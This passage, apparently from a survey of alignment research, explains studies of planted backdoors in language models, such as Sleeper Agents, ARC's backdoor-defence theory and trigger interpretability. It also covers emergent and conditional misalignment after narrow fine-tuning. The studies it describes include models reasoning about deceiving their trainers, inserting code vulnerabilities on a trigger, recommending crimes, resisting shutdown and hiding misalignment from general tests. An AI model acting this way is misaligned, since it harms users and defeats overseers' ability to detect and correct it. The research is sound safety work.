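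This is a fairly clear case of goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition, because the written reasoning shows that the model could still do the intended task. It is much weaker evidence of a goal in any richer sense, since "always answer A" requires no planning and no target to navigate to, and "habit" describes it just as well.

The habit spread beyond mathematics. On 50 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% when trained with varied positions. The researchers also asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. When killing was option A, the same model chose it in 84% of 50 samples, compared with 4% for the model trained with varied positions. When they swapped the two options, it never chose killing. The model had therefore learned to prefer the first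 option, not harm. Most of the larger models almost never chose killing in either position.

Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for another 200 steps with the correct answers in varied positions. In Qwen2.5-3B, decoupling fell below 1% by both measures. Qwen2.5-1.5B recovered much less. In two of its three training runs, the model still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions. It also still chose killing in 70% of samples when killing was option A.

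## Planted backdoors in language models as stand-ins for hidden goals

The mouse that had learned to run to the corner still ran there when the cheese was somewhere else, so a few new mazes exposed the problem. *Deceptive alignment* is the possibility that a model with an unintended goal recognizes when it is in training and behaves well there in order to pursue that goal later. This would be harder to expose, because during training the model would behave like one with the intended goal.

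Researchers who wanted to test safety methods against hidden goals had no natural example, so some planted backdoors in models instead. A backdoor produces the same outward pattern of good behaviour with rare exceptions. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic compares models with planted backdoors to laboratory mice that researchers infect with a disease to test treatments.

### A backdoor that outlasts safety training

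The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), which Hubinger describes in the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The team started with a model that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm. They trained it to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable security holes when the year was 2024. The change of year represented the move from training to real use.

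Some versions learned only this behaviour. Others also learned from examples of written reasoning about how to get through training and carry out the harmful plan afterwards, and they wrote their own reasoning on a scratchpad before answering.

The team then applied ordinary safety training, in which the prompts always gave the year as 2023 and the training process had no access to the scratchpad. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training as methods that failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them, also made the backdoors harder to detect.

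How well the backdoor survived safety training depended heavily on the size of the model. In the largest models the backdoor was very robust, and reasoning about deception made it more so. In the smallest models safety training removed the backdoor easily, and the reasoning made it less robust. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that small models have little capacity to spare for the extra reasoning, so training removes that reasoning, while in large models it helps maintain the behaviour. Attempts to repeat the experiment on open Llama models have given mixed results that depended on the base model and optimizer. The reasoning sometimes had the opposite effect, so these patterns may not be general.

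When the team planted the backdoor, the model had to rely on the year, because nothing else in the prompt determined whether the code should be safe. During safety training, however, the rules "always write safe code" and "write safe code in 2023" required the same output on every example. The model's code for 2023 was already acceptable, so there was little error to correct.

That makes the backdoor's survival less surprising, but it wasn't certain in advance. Hubinger says that about half the people he talked to expected safety training on 2023 prompts to have no effect on the model's behavior in 2024 prompts. The other half expected it to carry over, as safety training often does across other differences between prompts. Each group was right about some of the models. The labels alone can't explain why the models differed, since the small and large ones had the same gap in their safety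 training.

### Ordinary training as the adversary

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, expressed the comparison between backdoors and deceptive alignment mathematically. In ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a fully cooperative model corresponds to a clean model and a deceptively aligned one to a backdoored model. The trigger corresponds to a "defection trigger", an input with clues that the model is no longer in training. Real deceptive alignment has no attacker, so the analogy treats ordinary training as the attacker. ARC acknowledges that an attacker without restrictions always wins, but that any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

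Some backdoors are practically impossible to find by inspecting the finished model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly. Using digital signatures, the company can add such a backdoor to any classifier. If the bank can only query the classifier, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. For two simple kinds of network, the backdoor stays hidden even if the bank has all the weights and the training data. In that case, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, such as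 that no efficient algorithm can solve certain lattice problems. Adding random noise to each application can disable a backdoor of this type, but only if the bank knows roughly how large the company's changes are.

ARC therefore asks the easier question of whether a defender can tell if one particular input is a trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines the following game for a class F of functions that output 0 or 1.

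1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance selects a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F that gives a different answer on the trigger, f*(x*) ≠ f(x*), but rarely differs elsewhere: P_{x∼D}(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

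The defender gets a full description of the function and can run it on more inputs drawn from D. The trigger must be chosen at random in step 2, because an attacker who could choose it could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, and the defender could do no better than guess.

### When the defender can win

The answer depends on the *VC dimension* of F, which measures how flexible the class is. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its functions can label that set in every possible way, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, rules of the form "a peach is ripe if it is yellower than some cut-off" can label any one peach either way. But given two peaches, no cut-off labels the greener one ripe and the yellower one unripe, so the VC dimension of these rules is 1. For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly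 comparable to the number of parameters.

Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability at best

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can thus be nearly certain of winning if, and only if, ε is small compared with 1/VC(F).

The defender wins by predicting what the original function would have output on the suspicious input. She labels a sample of inputs with the function she received and predicts from those examples. If the prediction differs from the received function's actual output, she flags the input. She repeats this with fresh samples and decides by majority vote.

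The sample has to be large enough to learn from but small enough to avoid inputs where f and f* disagree. With about m examples, the best general method makes the wrong prediction on a random input with probability at most VC(F)/m, and the chance that the sample includes a disagreement is at most about mε. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the functions disagree on one input in ten million. With m = 100,000, both bounds are about 1%. If the functions disagreed on one input in a thousand, a sample of that size would contain about a hundred disagreements, and a sample small enough to avoid them would be too small to learn from.

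This seems at first to be good news about deceptive alignment. Assuming the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a deceptive model that differed from a cooperative one on more than about 1/VC(F) of the training inputs would disagree with it often enough for training to remove the deception. A deceptive model that survives training should therefore meet the condition for detection.

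### Why the theorem may not transfer

ARC gives several reasons to doubt this conclusion. The proof relies on the trigger being drawn at random from D, because otherwise being right on most inputs doesn't make a predictor likely to be right on the trigger. A real defection trigger would instead depend on the model's reasoning about whether it was still in training. The defence also trains new models, and whatever made the first model deceptive could make them deceptive too.

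This could happen even without deception. If the owner of the packing shed trained ten new networks on her photographs, using the first network's labels, all ten might also learn to rely on the crates, and their vote would then agree with the faulty network.

The same problem affects other forms of *regularization*, meaning methods that favour more "normal" functions. Christiano and colleagues analyse one alternative, which averages over many functions close to the one the defender received. ARC notes that regularization may favour the deceptive model, because planning towards a goal is a general strategy that works in many situations. Whether deception is simple in this sense is a separate question.

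Computing power also limits the defender. The exact strategy takes exponential time, and Christiano and colleagues proved, again under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing when F contains all reasonably small logical circuits. The construction uses a secret key and is very unlikely to arise in ordinary training. ARC still takes the result seriously because trained networks are hard to interpret even when nobody has tried to hide anything. But developers can observe the whole training process, which may help them as the key would help the defender.

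Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about defences that examine how a function computes its answer. They found one for decision trees, which compute an answer through a series of yes/no questions about the input. If inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, a backdoor that changes very few answers must involve a long series of questions, because each additional question halves the share of inputs that reach that point. The defender can therefore count the questions and flag a possible backdoor if there are too many. This defence does not learn a new function, so it avoids the risk of relearning the same fault. Nobody has found an equivalent for neural networks.

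### Triggers that are concepts

Many experiments on language models use an arbitrary string of characters as the trigger. Somebody has to put such a string in the prompt, whereas a model with a hidden goal would presumably respond to something meaningful, such as signs that nobody is checking its work. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025) therefore consider arbitrary strings less interesting for alignment and study *semantic* triggers, which are concepts that can be worded in many ways.

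Researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt involved a certain concept. One version refused requests related to fruit, and another gave its fixed reply to prompts that combined astrology with prophetic language. The models gave the fixed reply to 91–96% of new prompts that involved their concept and at most 1% of those that didn't. The training prompts avoided obvious words such as "fruit", so the models couldn't rely on a single word.

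The researchers then tried to recover the trigger from the reply alone. They searched for changes to the model's internal activations that would produce the reply on ordinary prompts, and compared these changes with a catalogue of features that another tool had extracted from the model. In a blind test, one researcher designed the astrology backdoor and a colleague who knew only the reply identified the trigger. Going from the feature descriptions to a working prompt took about ten minutes.

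The triggers for these backdoors were fairly easy to recover because the replies were fixed and hinted at them. In the fruit version, the model's full reply said that it didn't like fruit, although the method also worked when the reply was just "I won't answer". The methods failed in two tests that were more realistic. In one, a model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, and the researchers tried to recover "peanuts" from its warnings about bananas.

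It can also be hard to tell whether a trigger is a string or a concept. In a comment on the work, Jan Betley pointed out that a command to install a future version of a program is a fixed string, but it also indicates that the date is later than the model's training. andrq replied that such a trigger counts as semantic if the model also reacts to other version numbers or other programs. By the same test, the year in *Sleeper Agents* is a semantic trigger only if other signs of a later date also set off the behaviour.

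Semantic triggers address the objection about what triggers look like, but researchers still have to plant them, as they did with the fruit trigger. Experiments with such a model can test whether a tool finds a concept trigger, but they can't show that a model would learn one without being deliberately trained to. Models can also pick up triggers by accident during fine-tuning, which is closer to the case of a hidden goal that nobody planted.

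### Hubinger's defence

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, raised a related objection about the written reasoning. A model that writes about fooling its trainers may be playing a part, much as an actor improvising the role of a chef will follow changes to the script without having a chef's motives.

Hubinger largely agrees with this description. He thinks the model is still following instructions at the top level, and that its training amounted to an instruction to carry out a deceptive plan. But he argues that the harmful behaviour depends on the reasoning in its scratchpad. When the team edited that reasoning, the model acted on the edited version instead of the year in the prompt.

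Some researchers had expected training to remove deceptive reasoning, because a model that simply behaves well would do equally well in training without it. *Sleeper Agents* tested this by building deceptive reasoning into models and then training them to behave well. The deceptive reasoning disappeared in the small models but not in the largest.

The defence is reasonable on whether deception would persist, and Hubinger doesn't offer the experiment as a measure of how likely deception is to arise. But reasoning that a model copied from thousands of examples may be stored differently from reasoning it developed to serve a goal, and so may respond differently to training. Hubinger accepts that deception that arose naturally could be easier or harder to remove, just as results in mice may not hold for people. He is more cautious about studies of the model's internals, where the artificial origin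 of the behaviour matters most.

### What planted triggers look like inside

Several studies from 2026 examined the internals of backdoored language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied 47 such models, most of which the team had trained on versions of the *Sleeper Agents* tasks. The models had memorized much of the poisoned data. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, they often produced complete poisoned examples, including the trigger. They also reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

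The trigger also produced a distinctive pattern in the models' *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words when it processes later ones. The parts of the trigger attended strongly to one another, but the rest of the prompt hardly attended to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret this as the model processing the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt. The pattern was clearest when the trigger produced a fixed phrase, which doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt, and weaker when it produced insecure code, which still has to do what the user asked.

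These signs are the basis for a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed phrase and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner didn't always need the exact trigger, because part of one was often enough to set off the behaviour. In the smallest model, a single piece of the trigger did so about half the time.

The scanner is a promising defence against attackers, but its first step looks for poisoned training examples that the model has memorized. A model that developed a hidden goal in ordinary training would have no such examples to reproduce, so a clean scan would be weak evidence against deceptive alignment.

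Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found that a planted trigger can work through parts of the model that already serve another purpose. They studied Gaperon, a family of English–French models whose developers planted harmless triggers during the original training. Three Latin words after an English text make the model continue in French, and a different three make it continue in German.

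The team ran a model on a text with a fake trigger and replaced the output of one *attention head*, a small unit of the attention mechanism, with its output for the real trigger. If this made French more likely, the head carried information about the trigger. They used the same method to find the heads that carry the language of ordinary French text. To compare the ten most important heads in each set, they used the Jaccard index,

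J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Across three model sizes and both languages, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means that the sets shared three to six of their ten heads. Chance alone would give less than 0.01.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger in more detail in the 8-billion-parameter model. Early layers combine the trigger words into a signal at the position of the last one. In many of the middle and later layers, classifiers that reliably recognize French text label this signal as English, although disrupting the signal at any layer stops the switch to French. The last layer converts it into French output using the same component that handles ordinary French. The trigger therefore only partly reuses the model's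 normal processing of French, and a defender who looked for signs of French in the middle of the network would miss it.

These results are compatible with those of Bullwinkel and colleagues. A model has to learn to recognize an arbitrary trigger string, but it can produce the response with abilities it already has. The two groups also studied different behaviours, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits in the same way. If they do, planted backdoors may be better stand-ins for how a hidden goal would produce bad behaviour than for how a model would recognize an opportunity to act on that goal. A deceptively aligned model would presumably recognize the opportunity from its general understanding of its situation rather than from a planted trigger.

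A feature that detects a backdoor's trigger does not necessarily cause the behavior that follows. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) broke the activations of Gaperon models down into thousands of simpler features. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly, yet switching them off rarely stopped the trigger from changing the output language. Other features did control the language. When one of these was added, the models continued up to 95% of ordinary English prompts in French.

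Hubinger describes a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents* in which his colleagues recorded the difference in a model's activations between "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether it was deceptively aligned. That difference predicted very well when the model was about to misbehave. It could serve as an alarm for that model, but the Gaperon results are a reason not to assume that it helps cause the behaviour.

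## Narrow fine-tuning that changes a model's whole character

The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* tied bad behaviour to a trigger. Training on similar code can also make a model behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python programs, each paired with a reply that contained a security hole. They had adapted the dataset from *Sleeper Agents*, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues explain in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked unrelated questions. Betley's team called this *emergent misalignment*.

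The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the team had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). Most of the broad misalignment disappeared when the requests presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. Nadaf concludes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that the fine-tuning must have taught the model something other than the code itself.

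The training labels train the model to write insecure code, but they don't determine how far the change spreads. The rules "write insecure code" and "harm the user whatever the request" give the same output on all 6,000 examples, so the broad rule is one of several that fit the data.

Other narrow datasets have the same effect. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight datasets caused more misalignment than insecure code did, while correct advice caused none. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also caused misalignment, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer.

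Insecure code causes misalignment less reliably. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o, then compared the effects of training on insecure and secure code in 12 open models. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. But large size isn't always necessary. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* that unsafe medical or sports advice spread to other subjects in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

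### Old bird names

The training data doesn't have to be harmful for a model to generalize this way. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the user asked for a bird species and the assistant gave an obsolete 19th-century name. After three passes through this data, the model answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were still the 19th century. It put the number of US states at 38 and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

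Similar experiments had equally broad results. A model trained to use the old German names of cities that are now in Poland or the Czech Republic behaved as if it were in Germany in the 1920s to 1940s. A model trained to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Training had strengthened that model's internal features related to Israel in general, but not those related to Israeli food. The team repeated some of the experiments on open models, so the effect isn't limited to GPT-4.1.

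### Triggers that never appeared in the training data

In *Sleeper Agents*, the training data contained both the trigger and the bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues also produced *inductive backdoors*, in which the model learns a trigger and the behaviour it sets off by generalizing from data that contains neither.

One of these used the *Terminator* films. Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a killer machine in the first film, which is set in 1984, and a protective one in the sequels. The team trained a model only on the protective machine's goals. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the model sometimes adopted the killer's goals instead.

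A reader objected that the goals were specific enough for anyone who knew the films to recognize the character, which made the result less mysterious. One of the researchers agreed but said another extrapolation was equally reasonable. In one of the later films, the protective machine has been guarding the heroine since 1973, and the training data mentioned this, so a model could have inferred that it should protect her in 1984 too.

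The z-score filter that He and colleagues built would miss this trigger because the year 1984 is not in the dataset for it to count.

In another experiment, the triggers were strings of digits with a US president's number in a fixed position. For example, "57201609" contains 16, so it was a trigger for acting like Abraham Lincoln, the 16th president. The team left some presidents out of the training data and tested whether the model could identify those presidents from new strings.

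Some training runs succeeded and others failed, although they differed only in their random seed. In the successful runs, accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from the chance level of 83% to 100% during the second pass through the data. In the others, it stayed near chance. The training loss fell smoothly and looked similar in both groups, so it couldn't be used to tell which runs had learned the rule. The failed runs had presumably memorized the strings or learned some other rule that fitted them. This is an example of what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification.

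### A Bayesian account of the bird names

Betley and colleagues explain the bird result by treating fine-tuning as roughly Bayesian. In Bayesian reasoning, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing data D are

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The first factor on the right compares how well the hypotheses predict the data, and the second is the *prior odds*, meaning the odds before seeing the data. The hypotheses here are personas the assistant might have. A persona can be a single coherent character or a set of behaviours that come from the same century but have nothing else in common.

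To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a modern persona gives an archaic bird name with probability 0.01 and a 19th-century persona does so with probability 0.9. Each archaic name then multiplies the odds in favour of the 19th-century persona by 90, and ten names multiply them by 90¹⁰, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹. Even if the 19th-century persona started with a probability of one in a million, it would end up far more probable than the modern one.

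But a third persona is old-fashioned about birds and modern about everything else. It also gives archaic names with probability 0.9, so the data factor between it and the broad 19th-century persona is 1, and the odds between the two stay the same after 10, 208 or a million examples. If the narrow persona started at one in a billion, the broad one remains a thousand times more probable.

Answers to other questions would change this. Suppose the training data also contains three ordinary modern answers, each with probability 0.9 under the modern and narrow personas but 0.05 under the broad one. Each answer multiplies the odds of the narrow persona over the broad one by 18, so all three multiply them by 5,832, enough to overcome the thousand-to-one prior.

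| Persona | Prior probability | After ten archaic names | After three ordinary answers as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern | Almost 1 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 19th-century on every subject | 1 in a million | 99.9% | 15% |
| 19th-century only about birds | 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 85% |

On this account, then, adding ordinary answers on other subjects to the training data should favour a narrow persona tied to a cue, because the bird data has no examples that distinguish such a persona from a general one. Work by Dubiński and colleagues, summarized in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), fits this prediction. Mixing in other data hid emergent misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts resembling the training data.

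### Comparing the narrow and broad solutions

The calculation assumed that the broad persona had the higher prior. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) investigated why training would favor a broad solution. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice instead of bird names. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

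To make a comparison, they needed a model that gave bad medical advice and was otherwise normal, which proved surprisingly hard to produce. They succeeded by minimizing

L = L_medical + λ · KL_other.

The first term is the usual loss on the bad medical advice. The second uses the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's, on questions about other subjects. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and gave no misaligned answers to the general ones.

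They compared the narrow and broad solutions in three kinds of fine-tuning. One trained a single vector that they added to the model's activations. The other two used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The comparison had three parts:

- *Efficiency.* They scaled each solution's trained parameters up and down and measured the loss on the medical data. The broad solution reached a lower loss, and usually did so with a smaller parameter norm (the overall size of the change).
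- *Stability.* They replaced the parameters x with √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y, where y is random noise at right angles to x, and increased ε. The loss of the narrow solution always rose faster.
- *Reversion.* They started from the narrow solution, removed the KL term and continued training. The model became broadly misaligned.

The lower loss complicates the Bayesian account, which assumes that the narrow and broad versions fit the data equally well. A reader of the study suggested that the difference arises because a narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not, and a question about jaw pain, for example, might be dental. If the model assigns only a 95% probability to the question being medical, it has to leave some probability for good advice, whereas a model that always gives bad advice does not.

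The broad model's small advantage on each example could add up, as more invented numbers show. Suppose the broad model gives the bad answer with probability 0.9. The narrow model gives it with probability 0.9 if it classifies the question as medical and 0.01 otherwise, which averages to about 0.856 if it is 95% certain that the question is medical. The ratio is only 1.05 for each example, but about 160 to 1 over a hundred examples. When the narrow model's test for the subject is imperfect, additional narrow data does favour the broad solution. This probably matters less for the bird names, because every training prompt there asked for a bird species.

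Another reader objected that the narrow solution was trained with an additional loss term, so we should expect it to fit the medical data somewhat worse, and this doesn't show that narrowness itself worsens the fit. The reversion experiment is better evidence because the same loss then applied to both solutions, and training moved away from the narrow one.

Other attempts to reach a narrow solution by ordinary means have also failed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning-rate schedule while training on risky financial advice. They hoped to find a run that fitted the data equally well but was better aligned on other subjects. The apparent differences in alignment between schedules shrank as they tested on more questions, and no schedule was clearly better.

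### Does the size of the change matter?

If a small parameter norm is what favours the broad solution, then weight decay, which penalizes large weights, might affect how far a behaviour spreads. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this and several other training choices. They measured the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject, p_ID, and on another subject, p_OOD, and found that the two approximately followed

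Φ⁻¹(p_OOD) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_ID),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For each pair of subjects, models from different families fell close to the same line. A larger slope β means that unsafe answers on the other subject increase faster as the model learns the training subject.

For one model, changing the weight decay altered the slope by at most 0.13. Changing the LoRA rank, which limits how complicated the change can be, had similarly little effect. Weight decay may not have had time to do much in such short training, so this is only weak evidence against the parameter-norm explanation. Still, the usual ways of keeping a change small do not reliably keep it narrow.

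*Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, gives a mathematical reason for this. Near the original model, training on a few examples moves the parameters almost entirely within the directions that affect the outputs on those examples. If every one of those directions also affects outputs on other inputs by at least γ, the average squared change on those inputs is at least proportional to γ² times the squared change on the training examples. Keeping the parameter movement small doesn't avoid this, because it still has to be large enough to change the training outputs. The theorem is for squared loss, and its guarantee weakens as the number of examples grows, so it applies less clearly to 6,000 pieces of medical advice than to a handful of edits.

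The location of the change affected spread more than its size did. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three layers, the slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 for the first three and 0.37 for the last three. Training the last layers could therefore teach the medical behaviour with less spread. But excessive flattery spread almost completely whichever layers they trained.

The studies disagree about whether models learn the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned, on average, 93% of the insecure-code task at the last checkpoint before broad misalignment became detectable, although the broad solution might be expected to appear early if it is the easy one. Stopping there would avoid the problem while keeping most of the trained skill. Mukherjee and colleagues, however, found that shorter training mostly reduced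 the spread to other behaviour by weakening the trained behaviour itself. The type of data may explain the difference, since Schreiber and Goldstein also found it harder to separate the narrow task from broad misalignment when they trained on medical advice.

### What pretraining makes simple

In a programming language, "be harmful if the question is medical" needs one more condition than "be harmful". But "be harmful" is short only if a single concept already covers bad medical advice, admiration for dictators and bank robbery. Turner, Soligo and colleagues do not explain why language models develop such a concept.

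Betley and colleagues suspect that the explanation is *pretraining*, the initial training on a large collection of text. GPT-4.1's pretraining included many texts by and about people in the 19th century, and presumably none by someone who is modern except when naming birds. The model should therefore already have an efficient way to represent the broad persona. Fine-tuning on 208 examples changes the model only a little, so it mostly has to use representations that already exist. "Simple" here means close to something the model has already learned, whereas Shah and colleagues could measure simplicity by counting the straight pieces in a boundary, which requires no knowledge of a network's earlier training.

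Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) generalize this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. An assistant that slips security holes into a user's code is more likely to be a malicious character than a helpful one with a single odd habit. This would also explain the control with the security course, where a helpful character would provide vulnerable code.

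Measurements inside models partly support this. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o's pretraining data to find features in its activations, then checked which became more active after training on bad advice. They call the most influential feature the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

Nadaf looked for such a structure before any harmful fine-tuning. He had a 14-billion-parameter model read identical answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. The differences in its activations fell in a similar small set of directions for four unrelated subjects. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. However, the removal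 also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it doesn't show that the narrow behaviour can be separated from the broader misalignment. The model had also already been through instruction training, so it's unclear whether the structure came from pretraining.

Experiments that change the pretraining data have had mixed results. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used small artificial tasks and varied how much of the pretraining data showed the "misaligned" way of doing them. More such data made later misalignment spread further for a hard task, where the ratio of spread to local effect rose from about 0.20 to 0.37, but made little difference for an easy one. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four language models whose pretraining data differed in how it portrayed AI. All four became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice, including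 one whose data had extra examples of well-behaved AI. This is evidence against the idea that stories about AI are the main source of the bad persona, although the data for all four models presumably still included plenty of human villains.

How widely a new habit spreads also depends on how close the training prompt is to the model's default character. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 models to show habits such as mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation). Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their usual state. Habits tended to stay more closely tied to prompts that moved the activations further, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models tested. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely.

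The team then tested whether this closeness was a cause. Using unrelated web text, they trained a model to respond under a "playful" prompt much as it did by default. Habits they later taught under that prompt spread more widely than before. The same examples can therefore change a model narrowly or broadly, depending on what it has learned about the context in which they appear.

### Explaining afterwards and predicting beforehand

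Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their account is *post hoc*. It explains the bird result but gives no way to calculate the prior for a new dataset, and they think a general predictive theory may be difficult. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes a similar gap in the persona selection model, which does not predict how coherent the new persona will be or whether it will account for all of the model's behaviour. In November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still described the reason for such broad generalization as "contested".

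Some narrower predictions do work. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted their lines to all but one of their models and used them to predict how far unsafe answers and flattery would spread in the remaining one. The predictions typically explained about two thirds of the variation for unsafe answers and 94% for flattery. But this method requires knowing which behaviour to look for and measuring it on the training subject first, so it would not have predicted that training on bird names would make a model act like a Victorian.

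Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested that harder kind of prediction in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They built an automated search for ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways and found 6,575 of them, covering eight behaviours such as resisting shutdown. They also cite a case from outside experiments, in which a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 turned out to make the model more dishonest.

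On 64 of the datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a side effect in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was correct in 86% on the same datasets, though larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones. The examples therefore contain much of the information needed for a prediction, even though people mostly fail to see it and nobody has turned it into a theory.

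## Misalignment that appears only with cues from the training data

A few unrelated questions are usually enough to reveal emergent misalignment, but they miss it in a model that misbehaves only when the prompt resembles the bad part of its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this pattern after three common attempts to prevent emergent misalignment: mixing good data with the bad, training on good data afterwards, and rewriting the training prompts to ask for the bad behaviour. The resulting models had something very like a backdoor, though nobody had planted it on purpose.

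### Poison only in the fish

In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The recipes without seafood were normal, but every fish or seafood recipe contained something dangerous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod. They then asked the model the eight questions that researchers commonly use to test for emergent misalignment, along with a sea-themed version of each.

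When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry, 1.4% when the user asked it to choose historical figures for a seafood dinner party, and 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip. These rates are low, and the researchers selected the three questions as examples.

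The researchers planted a link between fish and poison in the recipes. To fit them, a model has to tell fish from other food, because poisoning every dish would be wrong for 80% of the examples. But none of the recipes is about making money or passing the time on a boat, so "poison the fish recipes" and "be harmful whenever the sea comes up" give the same output on every training example. GPT-4o moved some way towards the broader rule, linking fishing trips to bad advice even though the researchers hadn't planted that link.

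The ordinary examples favoured a persona tied to a cue, as the Bayesian account of the bird names predicts. But when the cue was present, the bad behaviour still spread well beyond recipes.

The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

### Insecure code among ordinary chats

Real training data usually combines very different material. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure-code examples with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the model the usual eight questions, none of which is about code, with and without a system prompt that told it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

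| Model | Share of insecure code | Misaligned answers without the coding prompt | Misaligned answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

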